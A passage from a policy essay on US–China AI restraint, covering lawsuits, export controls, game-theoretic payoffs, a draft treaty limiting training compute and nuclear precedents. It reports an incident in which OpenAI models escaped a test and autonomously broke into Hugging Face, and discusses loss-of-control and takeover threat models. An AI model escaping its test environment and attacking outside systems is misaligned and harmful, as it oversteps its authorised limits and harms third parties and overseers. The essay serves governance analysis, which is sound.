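Criminal law is poorly suited to this case. The main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that a 1990 British statute may not cover someone who carelessly releases a dangerous system.

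California tried civil law instead. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calls it a "public nuisance". Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his office's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that other states also wanted answers.

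Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The order to change practices could matter more than the loss of profits, because in the game, a company that forfeits its profit only after a catastrophe has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so it still advances.

The European Commission has a law specific to AI, the AI Act, under which it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of yearly sales since August 2026. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, partly to learn whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts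 research, and both companies were testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, while the lawyers in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) dispute the law's reach.

The research exemption would be a serious loophole in an international agreement. Companies usually run their most capable models internally before they sell them, so a rule that applies only once a model is sold does not cover the period that a rival state would worry about most.

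### Turning a promise into law

A government that promises other countries restraint has to make that promise binding at home. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Congress often has to pass a further law before the treaty binds companies. An executive order is quicker, but the next president can cancel it. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The federal government's most developed guidance on AI risk was voluntary.

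Kissinger and Allison argued that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas the state of the art in AI may advance while negotiators are still talking. A treaty takes even longer if it needs new laws in two countries.

California, New York and Illinois have moved ahead of Congress with laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but they define the term narrowly. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in. They add that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies'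 internal use of AI. Because of these gaps, the federal government could be in breach of a treaty without knowing it.

### Competition and lobbying at home

Companies race each other within countries as well as across borders. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, attributes weak safety work to intense competition and notes that a few companies collect the rewards while everyone bears the risks. If holding back meant losing customers worth 2 to a competitor in the same city, the liability needed to make a company hold back would rise from 15 to 25.

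In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) reach a similar conclusion after meetings with companies, academics and officials. They find that responsible practices are spreading unevenly in the AI industry and that self-governance will not be enough. They call managing AI risk a collective action problem and say that governments have to set minimum standards for everyone and coordinate them internationally.

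A rule that binds all competitors removes each company's fear of losing customers to the others, which may be why some companies have asked for one. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of licensing. Supporting licensing is easier than accepting a particular limit, though. A cap on training would cost a handful of companies a great deal and give everyone else a small reduction in risk, so those companies have much more reason to lobby than anyone else does. Officials may also have to ask them what the cap would cost.

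Lobbying can also shape the regulator. In Hendrix (2026), *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the industry to regulate itself through its own organisation. Such a body would understand the models well, but a foreign government would still want to know who could overrule the member companies.

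### Governments that need their companies

Governments know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to widen if the companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research. A government that wanted to limit a capability would often have to rely on the developer to learn that it existed.

Armed forces have also come to rely on the same suppliers. Lawfare reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all his department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop those restrictions. Hegseth first threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred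 military contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he still allowed six months for the handover to another provider. The delay suggests that the government could not easily do without Anthropic.

The courts then disagreed. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* quotes a judge who called the Pentagon's action "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April an appeals court in Washington let a Pentagon declaration stand while it reviewed the case, although a California judge was still blocking a wider government ban. In September a senior official insisted that the label still applied, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains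 a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The dispute complicates the objection because the company wanted more restraint than its government did. Private developers can slow the use of AI as well as speed it up. But a rival state can't rely on a supplier's contract terms for its security, because the Pentagon can hire a different supplier.

### Trade secrets and open borders

Checking what a company has done requires access to the information it most wants to keep secret. After the July break-in, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, set out what independent investigators would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A competitor would pay a great deal for the same access. Companies might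 grant it to an American research group that signs a confidentiality agreement, but they would be less willing to grant it to inspectors from a rival power, and their own government would probably object before they did.

Staff, capital and models also cross borders, which limits what any one government can promise. If a country restricted training, researchers could move to one that did not, and investors could follow them. Companies can also threaten to leave when they argue against strict rules. It is uncertain how many would go, since they would need large data centres and advanced chips in the new country.

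Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much easier to move than data centres, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack against it, the safeguards on paid American models hindered the work, so its staff turned to Chinese models whose weights are public. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told Hendrix that these models were useful for defence and probably for attack too. Once a company has published weights, neither it nor its government can withdraw them.

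### American and Chinese power over developers

The American government has more power over its AI developers than its thin legislation suggests. On 12 June 2026, without any new law, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everybody, which kept a leading commercial product off the world market for more than two weeks. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

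The letter rested on existing export rules, and Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order when Anthropic announced it. Export law is also the wrong tool for a treaty on restraint, because it governs who receives a technology and gives the government no general power to stop American staff from training a model for American customers. Under the June rule, giving a Chinese treaty inspector access to the models would have required a licence.

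China's formal rules also have gaps. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and registration for certain services offered to the public, but they don't cover models that a developer keeps for research or internal use. The government's informal power is much greater. The Communist Party has organisations inside large private firms, and officials influence their licences, loans and share sales. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position would be unlikely to get a judge to block the state's decision.

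Chinese firms are therefore probably easier to commit, but it isn't clear that Beijing wants to commit them. Before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, press reports suggested that China might restrict exports of its models, perhaps including public weights. Xi Jinping's speech there suggested continued openness, which Webster connects to China's offer to developing countries of AI that does not depend on American providers. Webster added that he "wouldn't bet on it going forever", because Chinese policy also requires technology to be secure and controllable.

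Beijing's control also makes its promises harder to check. The world learned about OpenAI's break-in from the victim and the company, then from lawyers, reporters and a hostile attorney general. A Chinese government that can order a developer to stop can also order it to keep quiet. So although Beijing could keep a promise more easily than Washington, it would have more trouble proving that it had. Few foreigners would believe Beijing if it blamed a breach on a disobedient company.

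Nguyen, who worked on cyber talks between the two countries for more than a decade, said that trust had been low from the beginning. He expects serious agreement only after a damaging incident forces it. American drug regulation has a similar history. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress first required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety in 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than a hundred people.

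Webster pointed to a less demanding option, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own developers without waiting for a formal deal. Both governments have a selfish reason to do this, because criminals can use AI against either of them. They could then have working regulators at home by the time they are ready to negotiate.

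### States already answer for private conduct

Governments have long made promises about private conduct. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land across the border in Washington State. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities, so a private firm needs a government's permission to launch a rocket. The treaty banning chemical weapons also requires its members to police their own industries.

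This answers the claim that a treaty cannot bind a state over things it doesn't own. A similar rule for AI would have made the United States answerable for OpenAI's break-in, which would have given Washington its own reason to license such tests or recover the cost from the company. Such a rule is a weaker answer to the worry about catastrophe. Canada could pay for damaged farmland, but no government could compensate a rival for losses on the scale that common security is meant to prevent, so supervision has to work before the harm occurs.

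### A few firms and chip suppliers

Supervision may be feasible because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. *Certified Safe* put the cost at over $100 million per model in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. A regulator would therefore have a small number of models to watch.

The proposal borrows from how American regulators certify aircraft designs. A company planning to train a model above a threshold of computing power would first need permission, and would have to describe the model, the timetable and the abilities it expected the model to have. The regulator would monitor the training and work with the company to draw up safety requirements and experiments to test them. The company could sell the model only if it passed, and conditions would continue to apply afterwards. These rules would apply to the company at the point in the game when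 it decides whether to advance.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. A company might use a model internally without permission, and OpenAI's models escaped in a similar situation. Reliable experiments do not yet exist for every danger, a threshold of computing power may cover the wrong models, and the paperwork could slow American companies down. A matching Chinese scheme would partly address the last concern.

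Chips give governments a second point of control. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design and make. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore treats controls on specialised chips as a way to enforce a long halt in dangerous development, even against an unwilling developer. A government that could trace large shipments would know roughly who was able to train a frontier model, without reading anybody's code. Chipmakers are also private companies with reasons to want more sales, but there are few of them and their factories are hard to move.

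Concentration makes regulation politically harder, since a handful of very rich companies on which the armed forces rely can resist a regulator better than a thousand small ones. It may also be temporary. Kissinger and Allison stressed that AI is digital and that advances can come from small laboratories, contrary to the picture in *Certified Safe*. Both accounts can be right at different times, because the first developer to reach a new ability usually needs enormous computing power, and others later reach it more cheaply through better methods, distillation or published weights. Supervising a few firms could delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give governments warning of it, but the delay would last only as long as the ability remained expensive.

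## The reply that rivals can restrict the most dangerous AI and keep most benefits

The reply closest to the Palme Commission's doctrine is that states can restrict the most dangerous AI without giving up much, whereas the objections so far mostly treat AI as one thing that a state either builds or gives up. According to this reply, the gravest danger comes from a narrow class of systems, above all superintelligence, which would endanger the state that built it as much as the rival state. Both governments would then have the selfish reason for restraint that the Commission relied on, and their companies could keep selling everything else.

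The reply fails if leaders do not believe the danger is shared, or if most of the benefits come from the dangerous systems.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs of people who want the United States to race are reasons against racing. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme for AGI.

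The case for racing has two premises:

1. Decisive advantage: the first state to have superintelligence could overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Informed, defensive states: governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and describe three dangers, the first of which is war. A government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. The project would be very hard to hide because it would need huge data centres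 and a great deal of electricity. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own builder if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival, leaving engineers the least time to work out how to control it.

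The last danger is a coup at home, which would be much easier because the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American government that raced to protect democracy from China could therefore still lose it to a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

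That low figure depends on winning alone being worth almost nothing. This would be true if states wanted only to survive, since mutual restraint already lets them survive. But governments usually want wealth and influence too, and Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If a lone winner got 12 instead of 2, their example would become a prisoner's dilemma.

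Another of their examples shows how much a fearful government still needs to know about its rival. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead. An agreement changes that decision only if it lowers the government's estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

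If superintelligence would not give a country a decisive advantage, as James Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests, the security case for racing to build it fails. Countries would still compete for ordinary economic and military gains. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman do not object to that competition, and they think the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

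### The case against racing to AGI

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from a longer list of possible failures. AI might take control against its makers' will, or a small group might use it to seize power. A frightened rival might start a war to stop the project. A series of smaller disruptions might end in collapse, or people might gradually hand over decisions until they no longer controlled anything important. Better alignment research directly addresses only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

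They argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can stop. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

They start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other state gets 0. They then lower the 2 to 1 to account for the risks of a race, and the 4 to 3 to reflect doubts that a lead would bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

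This result is modest, even though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers. A state that races alone now gets 3, the same as under mutual restraint, and a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so states need another incentive to choose restraint. The authors suggest verification, and penalties strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. They also point out that a rival's choice is not fixed, since a state that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun.

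### Whether leaders believe the danger is shared

The members of the Palme Commission could visit Hiroshima to see what nuclear weapons do, but nobody has seen what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, so belief in the danger depends on forecasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers about AI that outperforms people at every task. Of those who answered, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

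But researchers and company executives do not sign treaties, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) draws the same contrast from their September meeting in Washington. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

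Public statements are weak evidence either way. Trump may worry more than he admits, and Xi can easily talk about human control even if he worries little, since the Communist Party wants to control technology anyway. The dialogue shows that some officials worry about accidents or misuse, but that worry is much weaker than the belief that superintelligence would ruin whoever built it.

The difference matters because preserving benefits cannot satisfy a leader who sees only a small shared danger. In the earlier game with a gain of 15, a leader expects 11 from advancing alone if they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2, but 21 if they put it at 0.1. At the lower estimate, even an agreement that preserved all 15 points of gain would need penalties to hold.

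### A draft treaty to halt the most capable models

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for governments that accept that superintelligence is dangerous. It would stop the development of superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which they think could take decades. Since nobody knows which step would produce a superintelligence, the treaty would also stop work that leads towards one. The United States and China would run an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would carry out the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty.

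The main measures are:

1. Limit training. The treaty counts the arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers open their code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve before training begins. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10²³ operations.
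2. Find the chips. Within 120 days, governments register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site.
3. Track new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor stops making AI chips.
4. Watch how people use the chips, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner switches it off.
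5. Restrict research that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work.
6. Enforce the rules with inspections at short notice, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unregistered cluster could not easily train a forbidden model. But the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, and the same sixteen chips, worth half a million dollars, could do it in a week. This is why the authors would restrict research, though they say they dislike doing so.

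People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. Companies could build AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could exempt safe projects from the training limits. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

Frontier developers would still have to stop training better general models, which is their main activity. The training limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. Chip companies would have to give up research on faster and more efficient AI chips, and the council could limit how many chips they made. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers. Some would probably lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent for keeping such people in other work, a centre established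 in 1994 that found peaceful employment for Soviet nuclear scientists.

They acknowledge the draft's weaknesses. It would cost industry and financial markets money, end the American lead and forgo some useful AI. It would also give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse, although the authors think that leaving superintelligence to a few people would be worse. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits are guesses. A new method that needed little computing power could defeat the whole system without warning. Because the chips would still exist, a country that abandoned the treaty might advance quickly before others could respond.

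The most pressing weakness in late 2026 is that the models people are allowed to keep might help them do forbidden research, which would undermine the research limits. Scher and colleagues wrote that models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once a model could, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would need much more intrusive monitoring. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025.

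### How much of the gain an agreement preserves

In the game, a state that advances alone gets 11 points. An agreement between states that are certain of each other is therefore stable only if each keeps at least 11 of its 15 points of gain, or about 73 per cent. Each can give up 4 points because the expected loss from advancing alone exceeds the value of the lead by 4. This margin does not grow with the gain, so a treaty must preserve a larger share of the gain when people expect more from AI. If AI were worth 40 points, for example, the agreement would have to preserve 36, or 90 per cent.

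Real governments are never certain what their rivals will do. The table shows how likely a rival's restraint must be for a state to prefer restraint too, assuming the state keeps the permitted benefits even if the rival cheats.

| Gain preserved, out of 15 | Share | Probability needed that the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 73% | 100% |
| 12 | 80% | 90% |
| 13 | 87% | 80% |
| 14 | 93% | 70% |
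| 15 | 100% | 60% |

Each point preserved lowers the required confidence by ten percentage points. A treaty that only just exceeds 73 per cent would need almost perfect inspection, and even one that gave up no benefits would require much more confidence than the 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Rivals would probably keep a large share of the benefits. Firms could spend years finding uses for the models they already have. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so banning it would not reduce current income. Some of the promised gains may also never arrive, because a system that nobody can control would not reliably cure diseases for its owners.

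A halt may also postpone benefits instead of destroying them. If the whole gain arrived ten years late, a government that discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would value it at 74 per cent of its full worth. After a twenty-year delay, the figure would be 55 per cent. This argument therefore supports a short halt much more strongly than the longer one that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

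But the largest benefits and the largest dangers may come from the same abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that AGI would supply a vast amount of skilled labour and accelerate research, which might raise growth and speed up medicine but might also let one state dominate others. A government that wants AI mainly to do the work of a million scientists would not get most of that benefit from a better diagnostic tool.

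Research is even harder to separate than products. A cheaper training method helps both a hospital building a diagnostic model and a secret project building a superintelligence. A more efficient chip saves electricity in an ordinary data centre and makes a hidden one harder to find. Scher and colleagues would allow applied research that does not advance general abilities, but researchers often cannot tell in advance which kind of result they will get. The draft requires a secure system for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. Companies would also have a strong reason to present general research as medical research.

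Katzke and Futerman accept part of this. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

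So the share of benefits that rivals keep depends on where negotiators draw the line. A ban on superintelligence alone would preserve nearly all the benefits, but nobody could say beforehand which training run would break it. A limit of 10²⁴ operations allows a wide margin for that uncertainty, but forbids many models that are probably harmless. It might preserve most of what AI earns today, but much less of what its promoters expect it to earn. The share would also differ between countries, with the leader giving up more than its rival. If even one state kept too little, restraint would be unstable unless transfers from others made up the difference.

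### Inspections and company secrets

If arms are as wasteful as the Palme Commission thought, it is odd that states so rarely agree to limit them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman propose an answer in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also reveal how to attack it. If confirming this requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no inspection system will work, and both sides prefer to pay for an arms race. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control.

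The trade-off is especially hard for AI because, as Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued, its civilian and military uses are so difficult to separate. A commercial data centre may hold a developer's next model, the private data of thousands of customers and work for the army, all on identical chips. Satellite images and electricity records show roughly how large the site is. Katzke and Futerman think that such evidence could provide much of the verification, because it gives rivals no information they could not already get. From outside, however, a cluster training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions.

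Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors inside data centers, though some of their methods would expose very little. With the techniques of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could require slow network cables, which would hinder large training runs without anyone having to read the code.

Their rules for medium-sized training runs expose far more. Developers must show all their code and data. Inspectors may not take any data away, but the technical body may not withhold information from the American or Chinese government. A Californian company's methods could therefore reach the Chinese government even if they stayed secret from local competitors. A government that accepted these rules would be risking its companies' secrets, whereas the governments the Palme Commission addressed could choose which of their own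 military secrets to risk.

Protecting secrets leaves gaps in inspection. The draft allows less physical access to sensitive military sites, which are also the obvious places to hide a forbidden project. It requires the whole council to approve each short-notice inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A refusal would alarm the other side but would not show what was in the building. Managed access, which lets inspectors confirm compliance while a site hides unrelated secrets, could narrow these gaps if engineers can make it work for software.

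### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments took much smaller steps in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's account of the talks also mentioned joint efforts to prevent AI misuse, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*.

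The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because it covers ordinary AI too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list still uses the term "AI". CBS News also reports that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that analysts valued the new working groups although the summit brought no major breakthrough.

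The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term. It also reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. According to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

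The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A foreign inspector would struggle to check compliance, because even a person who approves every target a computer suggests is involved in the decision.

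The incident channel is probably the most useful result. After an accident like OpenAI's in July, American officials could use it to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, if the company had told them. Neither the channel nor the effort against misuse requires a state to give up any commercial benefit, which helps explain why both were easy to accept.

None of these announcements limits a training run, a chip or a company. Scher and colleagues describe one way governments might build up to the treaty they propose. Governments would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then add yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs, and only later agree to binding limits. The United States and China have taken some of the early steps. To give each other notice of training runs, they would first need to know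 what their own companies were planning.

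## Sharing AI's benefits in return for restraint

A state may gain more by breaking a limit on AI than by keeping to it. Some proposals would make up the difference by giving members AI services, computing power or money in return for their restraint. Any member that cheated would lose these benefits.

The benefit has to depend on compliance. In the game with a gain of 15, a state that advances alone expects 11, so it has a reason to break an agreement that leaves it with 8. A benefit worth 4 that it receives only while it complies raises the 8 to 12, so it stays. If it could cheat and keep the benefit, advancing alone would be worth 15 to it and complying 12, so it would still break the agreement.

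*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. Many of its supporters want to reduce poverty or help poorer countries build their own AI industries, and neither aim requires the recipient to give anything up. Benefit-sharing can support a security agreement only if recipients must accept restraints in return.

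### What states could share

| Benefit | Can the giver take it back? | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes, at once | Run services, and perhaps copy the model by distillation |
| Model weights | No | Run and alter the model unsupervised |
| Time in the giver's data centres | Yes, at once | Train or run models while the giver watches |
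| Chips | Hardly, after delivery | Train or run models with little supervision |
| Revenue | Only future payments | Buy anything, including chips |
| Safety and scientific results | No | Prevent accidents, treat diseases, perhaps build AI faster |

The benefits that are easiest to take back give the giver the most leverage and the recipient the least security.

Dennis and colleagues consider money the most flexible benefit, since recipients can spend it on things other than AI. Model access is worth little to people who can't get online, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023. Price matters too, since moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month in early 2025. That was 9 per cent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, although prices were falling quickly.

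Safety results seem the easiest thing for rivals to exchange, because each side gains if the other has fewer accidents. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which safety research can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. It also cites a history of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that complex safety technology was hard to share without a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

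### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried a similar bargain with nuclear technology. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency. The agency would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

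The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the large store of fuel that Eisenhower had described. Supplier governments preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the agency mainly inspected plants and gave technical help. Its own reserve of reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan, did not receive its first uranium until 2019.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a formal exchange. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article V offered cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but nobody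 received this benefit because the technology never proved practical.

Suppliers did deliver a great deal of ordinary nuclear technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little support for the view that concern about proliferation determined who got help. If this is right, suppliers did not consistently reward restraint, regardless of what the treaty said.

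The conditions also came late. The United States did not require customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities until 1978, and the main group of supplier countries followed in 1992. In 2008 that group exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty, so India got much of the trade that other countries had given up weapons to secure.

### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

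Fuhrmann (2009) concluded in *Spreading Temptation* that civilian nuclear aid makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. He found this effect even for aid that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. In his view, no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power stations instead and found a much weaker connection. Between 1945 and 2009, twenty-eight countries had power reactors, finished or under construction, and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

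Miller accepts that nuclear power programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but he thinks two political effects offset this. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign spies, so a country that has them is more likely to be caught trying to build a bomb. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran such programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

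The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help that have little to do with power stations. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in both studies. A government already considering a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, which would exaggerate the harm in Fuhrmann's results. Power programmes would also look safer than they are because a government that wants to keep its bomb secret has a reason to avoid them, as Israel did.

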